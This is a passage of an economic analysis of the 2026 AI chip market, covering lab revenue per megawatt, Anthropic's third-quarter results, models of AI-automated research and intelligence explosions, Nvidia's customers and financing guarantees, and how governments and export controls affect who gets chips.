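| Yearly rent per megawatt | Revenue needed per serving megawatt if 40% of compute serves customers | If 60% does |
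|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| $25 million | $63 million | $42 million |
| $40 million | $100 million | $67 million |
| $50 million | $125 million | $83 million |

A lab that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, and earns $50 million per megawatt from that share, earns $20 million per megawatt overall. It can afford a few expensive leases because it pays less under its long-term contracts, but it would need investors' money to pay $25 million per megawatt for all its compute. Dylan Patel thinks labs might earn $70–80 million per megawatt overall by the end of 2027, which would cover even the highest rent in the table.

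That forecast depends on the labs selling their best models, and Dylan Patel expects revenue per megawatt to stall or fall if they keep withholding some over safety concerns. An unreleased model can still help a lab's researchers, but it brings in no revenue from customers. If the labs stopped withholding models, he thinks revenue could reach $100 million per megawatt or more, and labs could then pay $50 million for a megawatt.

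Customers also keep much of the value that models create, and Dylan Patel thinks they keep most of it. He believes Jane Street and Meta gain far more from using Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes in profit by supplying them. If a customer pays a lab $20 for work that is worth $100 to the customer, the lab can use only the $20 to bid for chips. A lab without close competitors could charge more and bid higher, but it would risk driving away large customers that can run their own models.

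Competition was already lowering some prices in 2026. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to only about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's results for the three months to September 2026 show how expensive it can be to outbid others. Revenue rose by 47% to $17 billion, a slower rise than in the previous quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 77% to $9.9 billion. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

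The company blamed the loss mainly on compute it had bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Its bill for short-term compute was $5 billion, about half of the total. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, also paid about $5 billion in the quarter, though neither company's filing connects the two figures.

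The loss included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could afford to bid high for some time.

The change from one quarter to the next is a better guide to the value of extra compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second and earned $5.4 billion more in revenue. That is $1.26 for each additional dollar, compared with an average of $2.08 in the second quarter. The drop could reflect diminishing returns, with each new serving chip earning less. But the extra chips also cost more than the earlier ones, and Anthropic may have used more of them for research, which brings in no revenue at first. The figures can't separate these effects.

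Customers' opinions of the models probably mattered too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less attractive than its rivals'. He writes that many people disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter. If he is right about the models, a lab's revenue per megawatt can fall because a competitor improves, even when the lab's own compute is growing fast.

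This is a serious risk for a company that has promised to buy compute years in advance. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

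Anthropic intends to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would give up the SpaceX leases first, because they are expensive and easy to end. SpaceX would then have to find another tenant willing to pay as much, accept a lower rent, or use the chips for Grok.

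## When compute spent on AI research leads to better AI research

Anthropic's quarterly results give little idea of what its research chips are worth, because the chips' value depends on what the lab discovers. A lab runs experiments to find methods that let the same chips train a stronger model or serve more customers. If the stronger model can do some of the lab's research, each improvement helps produce the next.

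This loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, a term that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a lab can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas extra chips take years of manufacturing and construction. For the chip market, the question is whether a lab in this loop would have increasing returns to compute even if its returns in model quality and revenue diminish.

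### The growth equation

Economists usually describe progress of this kind with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency. If new methods let a lab train the same model with half the compute, A has doubled. The left side is the growth rate of A. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

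The exponent λ measures how much a larger research effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than two if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

If a lab doubles its researchers, progress speeds up at first, then slows as they use up the easier ideas. It returns to its old rate once software efficiency, A, has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles by the time progress returns to its old rate, and if r is 2, it quadruples.

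With human researchers, the process ends there. But if AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. I then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β (r above 1), meaning that doubling research input more than doubles software efficiency.

Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. They start from an estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The table compares their case with one based on figures for a chess program, where λ is 0.392 and β is 0.476.

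| Time needed for | AI research fields (r = 1.39) | Steady progress (r = 1) | Chess program (r = 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 52 months |

When r is 1.39, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. When r is 0.82, each doubling takes 6% longer than the one before. Even then, software becomes 512 times as efficient in a little over four years without any new chips, so a feedback loop that gradually weakens could still transform what a lab can do.

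The times in the table also depend on the starting speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. If we started from that speed, every time in the table would be twice as long.

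In the accelerating case, the equation, taken literally, gives infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push r below 1 before then, but they don't know how much progress is possible first. Training runs may also slow the loop, because they can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, methods would advance as much during a three-month run as they now do in two and a half years.

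### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from Stockfish, the chess program in the table. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers completed each day on a shared platform. They then fitted the resulting 255 data points with a version of the equation that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

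Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably but not certainly below 1. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input, would have given 2.4. They count tests rather than people as the research input, so the result is closer to a return on experimental compute than to a return on researchers.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall figure for progress, and they used the number of authors publishing papers as the input. One figure can't determine the equation's exponents, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and used the figure to narrow it.

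| Field | Efficiency doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The SAT figure is less certain than its range suggests, because its doubling time was derived by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a remark in another paper that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

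Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. These put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% range extends well below 1. Like the earlier estimates, they are based on counts of paper authors, so they share the same main weakness and add little independent support.

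In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that software progress would not accelerate by itself with a fixed number of human researchers. But they thought feedback from AI systems doing the research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Both later co-authored Chan's paper, so its similar conclusion isn't independent.

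All the estimates of r for AI research come from years when compute was growing fast, which probably biases them upward. Some of the gains that the equation attributes to researchers may have come from extra chips. For example, the Transformer saves the most compute at large scale, so its inventors would have seemed less productive if training runs had stayed small. However, most estimates leave out progress made after pretraining, which biases them downward.

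### Whether AI researchers need more chips for experiments

The equation has a single research input, but a lab needs both researchers and compute for experiments. AI could greatly increase the supply of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with each run lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

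If half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 ran experiments, these researchers would have only one chip for every 23 of them. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has a similar imbalance, with the leading company using 35% of its compute for experiments by the end of 2027 and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers themselves.

How much the shortage would slow progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Tom Davidson sets out the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a formula that economists often use to combine two inputs:

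research input = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is labour, both set to 1 at the start. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, an unlimited supply of AI researchers makes progress only about 30 times as fast, because L^ρ falls to zero and research input approaches 2^5, or 32. The limit is twofold at a ρ of −1 and about a thousandfold at −0.1. A bottleneck may therefore stop an acceleration very early, or only after progress has become far faster than it is today.

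In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from labs' past choices. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab will use σ% more compute per employee. In Davidson's formula, σ is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

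When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, the same condition as before. When σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, γ would have to be under 28%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If most of the rest is compute, progress would not accelerate.

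Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages and chip rental prices with research compute per employee. As compute got cheaper relative to staff, labs used far more of it per employee, and the paper estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. This would mean that labs can easily substitute one for the other, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI research from accelerating.

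Whitfill and Wu also measured research compute by how many experiments at the scale of a frontier model it could pay for. If the price of compute falls tenfold but frontier models become a hundred times as large, each such experiment costs ten times as much. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make frontier experiments indispensable. On this view, better methods don't relieve the shortage, because they make experiments and frontier training cheaper in the same proportion.

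The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a research compute figure only for OpenAI in 2024, when research compute was reportedly a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. This assumption made research and training compute move together, which probably explains much of the result for frontier experiments. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which implies a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would affect σ if it changed over the years, but not if it was the same for every lab and year.

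The 2.58 estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but compute becomes a bottleneck when the figure is below 1.

How much a lab learns from its research compute depends largely on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. If a lab can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of its frontier training run, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. AI researchers may get better at such predictions. But small experiments may miss the methods that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining methods raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

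Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments on research itself would help most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams random amounts of compute and AI labour and compare their progress. For less money, a lab could ask its managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much AI research AI does now

All these calculations start when AI can do the whole job. Labs have automated programming faster than the rest of research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By a broader measure that Chan and colleagues also report, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

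Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, that 4.5-point gain must at least double the lab's research output, or progress will slow. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

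Anthropic seems to have gained less than 15% in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found little clear benefit from AI in programming. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

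The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better methods triple efficiency each year, but the highest estimate they list is tenfold. With that estimate, if research input still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. But research input has probably grown faster than that. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less.

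Two assessments from November 2026 give very different impressions of how close models are to doing research by themselves. METR's report on research-relevant abilities found time horizons of up to 27 hours. It also found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, and that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models completed any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data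 centre.

The difference probably comes from the kind of work. In an optimisation task, a model can try a change, measure the result and try again. Epoch AI's tasks required judgement about what was worth finding and whether the answer was good enough. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them check one another might not solve the problem. But Epoch AI's staff mostly study the AI industry, and a model could be poor at that and still good at making training runs more efficient.

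Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in work that computers can check, such as programming and parts of mathematics. Progress might then stall as the methods that AI can't improve become the bottleneck. For example, if two parts of a training process each use half the compute, cutting one part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction between software improvements that let each chip supply more AI research and those that reduce the share of research tasks only people can do. A lab with millions of AI programmers but too few people to choose its projects would gain little from another million programmers. The paper's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion hold only if that compute doesn't become the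 bottleneck.

### What this means for chip buying

If experiments are the bottleneck, a leading lab will want many more chips, because AI labour will be plentiful and the lab's progress will depend on how many experiments it can run. This would fit Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But progress would be less likely to keep accelerating, because each new round of discoveries would require more chips, which arrive only as fast as factories can make them.

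If AI labour can replace experiments, a lab's progress may keep accelerating on the chips it already has. The lab could then get far ahead without first buying most of the world's supply. Other buyers might keep their chips for a while, but the lab could later outbid them because its much better models could earn far more from each chip.

If AI does the research and a lab increases its compute for experiments and for AI researchers together, the returns exponent for its research chips is λ. Doubling both multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1, because research is hard to divide among many workers. On that assumption, an extra chip never adds more to the speed of progress than the one before it. But over a longer period, the same chips can have strongly increasing returns if better software speeds up the research.

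Suppose AI does all the research at two labs that start with equally good methods, and the leader has twice as many research chips. If λ is 0.5, the extra chips make the leader's research only 41% faster at the start. Suppose also that the smaller lab starts at a pace that would double its efficiency every 4.5 months. If β is 0.7, both labs slow down, and after eighteen months the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the smaller lab's. If β is 0.3, both labs speed up, and the leader's methods are 37 times as efficient after the same period.

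This assumes that each lab keeps its discoveries secret. If every discovery leaked immediately, both labs would always have equally good methods, and the leader's only advantage would be its chips. Labs now keep only some of their discoveries secret, since papers, departing staff and distillation spread many of them.

Leaks also give away more when the field is moving faster. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs might keep their best models private for six months in such a period, for safety and competitive advantage. Rivals can't distil a model without access to it, so keeping models private would slow the spread of discoveries when a lead was most valuable.

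### When a lab would stop selling

A lab that can use its own models for research has to divide its compute between research and customers. Suppose its customers fall into three groups, who pay $20 million, $50 million and $100 million a year per megawatt. If one more megawatt of research is worth $30 million a year to the lab, it should stop serving the first group. It should stop selling altogether only if that value exceeds $100 million.

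That comparison leaves out the compute a lab can rent with its revenue. If a megawatt used to serve customers earns $50 million and renting a megawatt costs $12.5 million, the revenue covers the rent on that megawatt and three more. A lab that wants as much research compute as possible should therefore keep selling. At a rent of $25 million, the revenue covers only one more megawatt, and at $50 million it covers none. In a severe shortage, the lab may be unable to rent more at any price. Labs have more reason to keep compute for research when rents are high, when compute is scarce, or when they are in a race and chips that arrive next year would come too late.

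Patel thinks labs will use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers, though he says most people expect the opposite. Higher revenue per megawatt makes this possible. If a lab rents 100 megawatts at $12 million each, it can cover the rent by using about 34 of them to serve customers at $35 million in revenue per megawatt, or about 18 at $65 million. He expects labs to put the freed compute into research rather than pay dividends, because their executives and boards believe that more advanced AI will be worth much more.

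Shareholders might object if a lab moves compute from customers to training. Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a lab that moves a tenth of its 20 gigawatts. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion in annual revenue. Shareholders would have to believe the research was worth more than that, although nobody can measure its value in advance.

Dylan Patel argues that by August 2026 Anthropic had already begun to put a larger share of its new compute into research, a conclusion he calls "self-evident". He says the company was adding more compute almost every month. The monthly increase in its annualised revenue also rose sharply early in the year, but then levelled off. Patel reasons that this increase should have kept growing if the same share of new compute had gone to customers as before.

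The evidence is much less direct, because his argument works only if each megawatt used to serve customers kept earning as much as before. Anthropic's price cuts, stronger rival models or a summer lull could each have slowed revenue growth even if the company didn't change how it divided its compute. New chips may also have sat idle while the company set them up.

Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute spending on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to its filing. That is below Patel's 40% for labs in general and fits his claim, but a single figure can't show whether the share was falling. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding agents doesn't show a shift away from customers either, because it took place within the company's research compute.

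To test Patel's claim, outsiders would need to know how much compute a lab used each quarter for customers, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for what any lab spends on running AI for its own research.

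## How chip sellers, lenders and governments change who gets chips

A lab that highly values another chip still has to find someone to sell it one. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the financial year to January 2028, but that the company could supply only about 70% growth. On those figures, customers would get about 85% of what they want.

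In an auction, the price would rise until the shortage ended. Nvidia is raising its prices but still expects to be short of supply until at least January 2028. A seller that charges less than the auction price has to choose among its customers, and it can supply some who would have lost the auction.

The shortage is slow to end because chip factories depend on specialised equipment. Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that investing $6 billion in chip factories is enough to produce another gigawatt of AI chips every year. But the factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced machines a year by 2030. He thinks a large payment to Zeiss could speed up production, but doesn't expect anyone to make such a payment in the next few years.

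Much of the future supply already has a buyer. Kress said that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028, and that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. Nvidia also reserves memory and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers, and its commitments to them rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments help suppliers expand but may leave less capacity for other chip designers.

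### Why Nvidia gains from having many customers

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. A company that spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips could save at most $750 million by having its own chips made at the same cost. If designing those chips and writing their software cost $2 billion a year, the company would lose money. A company that spends $50 billion a year could save up to $37.5 billion before design and software costs.

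Even a chip somewhat worse than Nvidia's would give such a buyer bargaining power. A 10% discount for hyperscalers alone would have cost Nvidia $6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Google and Amazon already design their own chips, and an analyst on Nvidia's August earnings call asked about OpenAI's new chip, Jalapeño. Smaller customers seldom have this option. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, said on the call that they don't buy custom chips and need a complete system built for them.

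Dylan Patel thinks Huang is acting on this interest by financing neoclouds to create a "multipolar world", according to the summary of his view in Sequoia Capital's interview with him, *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*. Early deliveries of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems fit this view, since two of the five cloud companies that secwatch.observer lists as having them are neoclouds (CoreWeave and Nebius). Nebius was also due to be the first to receive another new Nvidia system, the Groq 3 LPX.

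### How concentrated Nvidia's sales are

The table combines Nvidia's revenue figures with those that secwatch.observer gives for the latest quarter.

| Quarter ending | Sales to hyperscalers | Other data-centre sales | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
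| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Nvidia's sales became much more concentrated up to late 2025 and then spread out across more customers, though this spreading may have stopped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's CFO, had expected customers other than hyperscalers to provide most of the growth in the October quarter, but hyperscalers provided about $11 billion of the $19 billion increase.

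The largest companies also use some of the chips in the "other" column. Kress said hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. The frontier labs rent from neoclouds too.

Figures for individual customers are harder to interpret because the quarterly and half-year shares moved in opposite directions. In the quarter to July 2025, two unnamed direct customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue (Fortune, 2025). A year later, only one accounted for more than 10%, at 16%, according to Hudson Labs, which compared the two filings. But Hudson Labs also reports that three customers made up 44% of revenue in the first half of the 2027 financial year, whereas two had made up 35% a year earlier.

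US companies have to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, so at least two of the three must have fallen below 10% in the July quarter after buying much more in the previous one. Because of such swings, a single quarter is a poor guide to customers' usual shares. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) adds that the filing doesn't show whether any of the three was the quarter's largest customer. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else, so these shares are weak evidence of who uses the chips.

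### When the seller also uses chips

Google and Amazon design chips, use them, rent them out and now sell some. Because they don't pay Nvidia's margin on their own chips, they can put them to uses that would not justify Nvidia's price. Suppose Google can make a chip for $12,000, an equivalent Nvidia chip costs $40,000, and either would be worth $30,000 to Google's own services. Google would make and use its own chip, although it would not have bought Nvidia's.

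If Anthropic offers $40,000 for Google's chip, however, that is $10,000 more than the chip is worth to Google's own services. Google should sell unless it expects to lose more than $10,000 by helping a competitor to its Gemini models. Once a company sells chips to outsiders, each chip it keeps costs it the price an outsider would have paid, so its low manufacturing cost no longer gives its own services an advantage.

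Having more companies design and sell chips does not necessarily mean that more companies will use them. Anthropic is buying Google's TPUs and installing them with the data-centre company Fluidstack, according to Dylan Patel. A large lab can pay engineers to adapt its software to a new kind of chip, but a small company may find this too expensive. So for now, sales of Google's and Amazon's chips help the largest labs most, although they also weaken Nvidia's hold on the market and could lower prices for everyone.

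### Why lenders want one large tenant

Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $60 billion, so a 100-megawatt one costs about $6 billion. If a neocloud borrows $4.8 billion of this at 8% interest and has to repay it within five years, before the chips are obsolete, it owes about $1.2 billion a year. At a rent of $15 million per megawatt, a fully rented data centre collects $1.5 billion a year, before electricity and other costs. If a quarter of the capacity is unrented, it collects only $1.1 billion, and the neocloud can't repay the lender.

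Kress said that lenders therefore typically require a long-term guarantee from a single customer, so the chips can go to that customer even when others would pay more. Suppose fifty start-ups each want two megawatts for a year and would pay $18 million per megawatt, while a lab offers $15 million per megawatt per year for the whole site for five years. Nobody knows whether the start-ups will still be renting in the third year, so the neocloud can get a loan only if it signs the lab.

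How much a guarantee helps a borrower depends on the credit of the company that gives it. Kress described the frontier labs as growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support, so even they often need a guarantee from a financially stronger company. Hyperscalers with good credit can borrow most easily, followed by labs with such guarantees, while start-ups usually have to rent the chips that these companies leave.

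Meta and SpaceX could build without a tenant because they had other ways to pay. If Meta borrowed on the terms above to build an empty 100-megawatt site, the repayments would take less than 1% of its advertising revenue. SpaceX had much less revenue, but investors were willing to fund it and it could use the chips for Grok. Companies like these can wait for the highest bidder, whereas a neocloud may have to accept a lower rent to secure its loan.

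### Nvidia as guarantor

Nvidia has begun to give neoclouds the guarantee that a large tenant would otherwise provide. Kress described an arrangement in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if the neocloud can't rent it out. For example, if Nvidia guaranteed $15 million per megawatt on 80 of a site's 100 megawatts, the neocloud would be sure of the $1.2 billion it owes and could rent to start-ups at $18 million per megawatt. If it filled the site, it would collect $1.8 billion, and Nvidia would get part of the $600 million above the guaranteed amount, on top of its chip sales.

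These guarantees let more users get chips because a neocloud no longer needs one customer for the whole site. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. That increase is about a sixth of the 30 gigawatts Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026, though some of the neoclouds' capacity serves labs and hyperscalers.

Nvidia gives much more support to the frontier labs than to neoclouds. It has invested nearly $50 billion in the labs and is working with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for their data centres. It also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease payments for a 4.25-gigawatt site that OpenAI will use. Hudson Labs reports that Nvidia has guaranteed $3.5 billion for neoclouds' land, power and buildings, and has committed to pay $29 billion for cloud services.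 Even if all $29 billion helped neoclouds, the two amounts together would be less than a third of the guarantee for OpenAI's site.

Helping OpenAI grow can fit with wanting many customers, because the site will use only Nvidia's chips. The guarantee makes it less likely that OpenAI will fill the site with Jalapeño chips. Nvidia is also supporting nearly 2 gigawatts for another frontier lab, which it didn't name. Nvidia seems to want several large labs and many small customers, all using its hardware.

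Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Not all of its support goes to financially weak buyers. The investor Tunguz links a rise in the average time customers take to pay, from 45 to 60 days, to buyers that need financing, but Kress attributed the rise to large purchases by customers with good credit.

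### What a bust would do

If demand for AI disappoints, these guarantees will fall due when Nvidia's own sales are weakest. In a Brookings Institution article, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Catalini drew a more hopeful lesson from the railways because the tracks stayed in use after their owners went bankrupt. Both lessons fit what happened after 1893, when bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

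If rents halve and the neocloud with the $4.8 billion loan can't repay it, its lender might sell the site for $3 billion to a company with cash. The new owner would have paid half what the site cost to build, so it could undercut neoclouds still repaying loans on sites built at full cost until they failed too.

In a bust, hyperscalers would be the most likely buyers of data centres. Nvidia might also end up with some, because it could have to take over leases it had guaranteed. Labs would be in a weaker position. Anthropic, which has about $895 billion of spending commitments, might sell capacity rather than buy it. Ownership would probably become more concentrated, but the chips would keep running, and lower rents would probably let more companies use them, at least for a while.

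### National buyers

Governments have reasons besides revenue to buy chips. A country with its own data centres can keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign company raises its prices or a foreign government cuts off access. Nvidia's sales for such projects more than tripled in the year to July 2026, mostly through regional neoclouds such as Yotta in India and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. Kress said countries give these neoclouds land and power that they would never give a foreign hyperscaler.

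A government's need for independence is strongest for its first few data centres, so its returns to compute probably diminish quickly. It may pay almost any price for a small amount of compute but have little interest in ten times as much. Suppose thirty governments each want 200 megawatts in 2028, whatever the price. Together they would take 6 of the roughly 70 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add that year, or about 9%. At an annual rent of $25 million per megawatt, each would pay $5 billion a year.

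National projects therefore add buyers, but mainly in countries that can afford them. The Dwarkesh Podcast also discussed whether hyperscalers' borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that earn little from AI. Some governments would then be unable to afford chips just as the labs were buying more. Countries also keep their independence only if they control how the chips are used. If a regional neocloud rents most of its chips to OpenAI, the market has one more owner, but most of those chips are still used by a company that was already in the market.

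### Export controls

US export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. Nvidia made less than 1% of its data-centre sales to customers in China in the quarter to July 2026, under US licences, and it assumes no sales of data-centre AI chips there in its forecasts. Chinese labs had avoided some of the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule in force since November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

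The rule frees only a small number of chips for other buyers. The 300 megawatts that overseas tenants vacated in November were about 1% of the capacity Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. The rule's effect on models could matter more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that if Moonshot lost all overseas access, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now.

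Companies around the world rent chips to run Moonshot's free Kimi models. If new versions come out half as often, those companies will fall further behind the leading labs and won't be able to pay as much for chips. So a rule aimed at Chinese companies could help American labs outbid small companies elsewhere.

Export controls also divide the world into separate markets. If Chinese manufacturers supply more of their own country's chips, American labs won't easily be able to buy those chips. A single lab would then find it harder to acquire most of the world's compute, though a few companies could still dominate each market.

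### Competition policy

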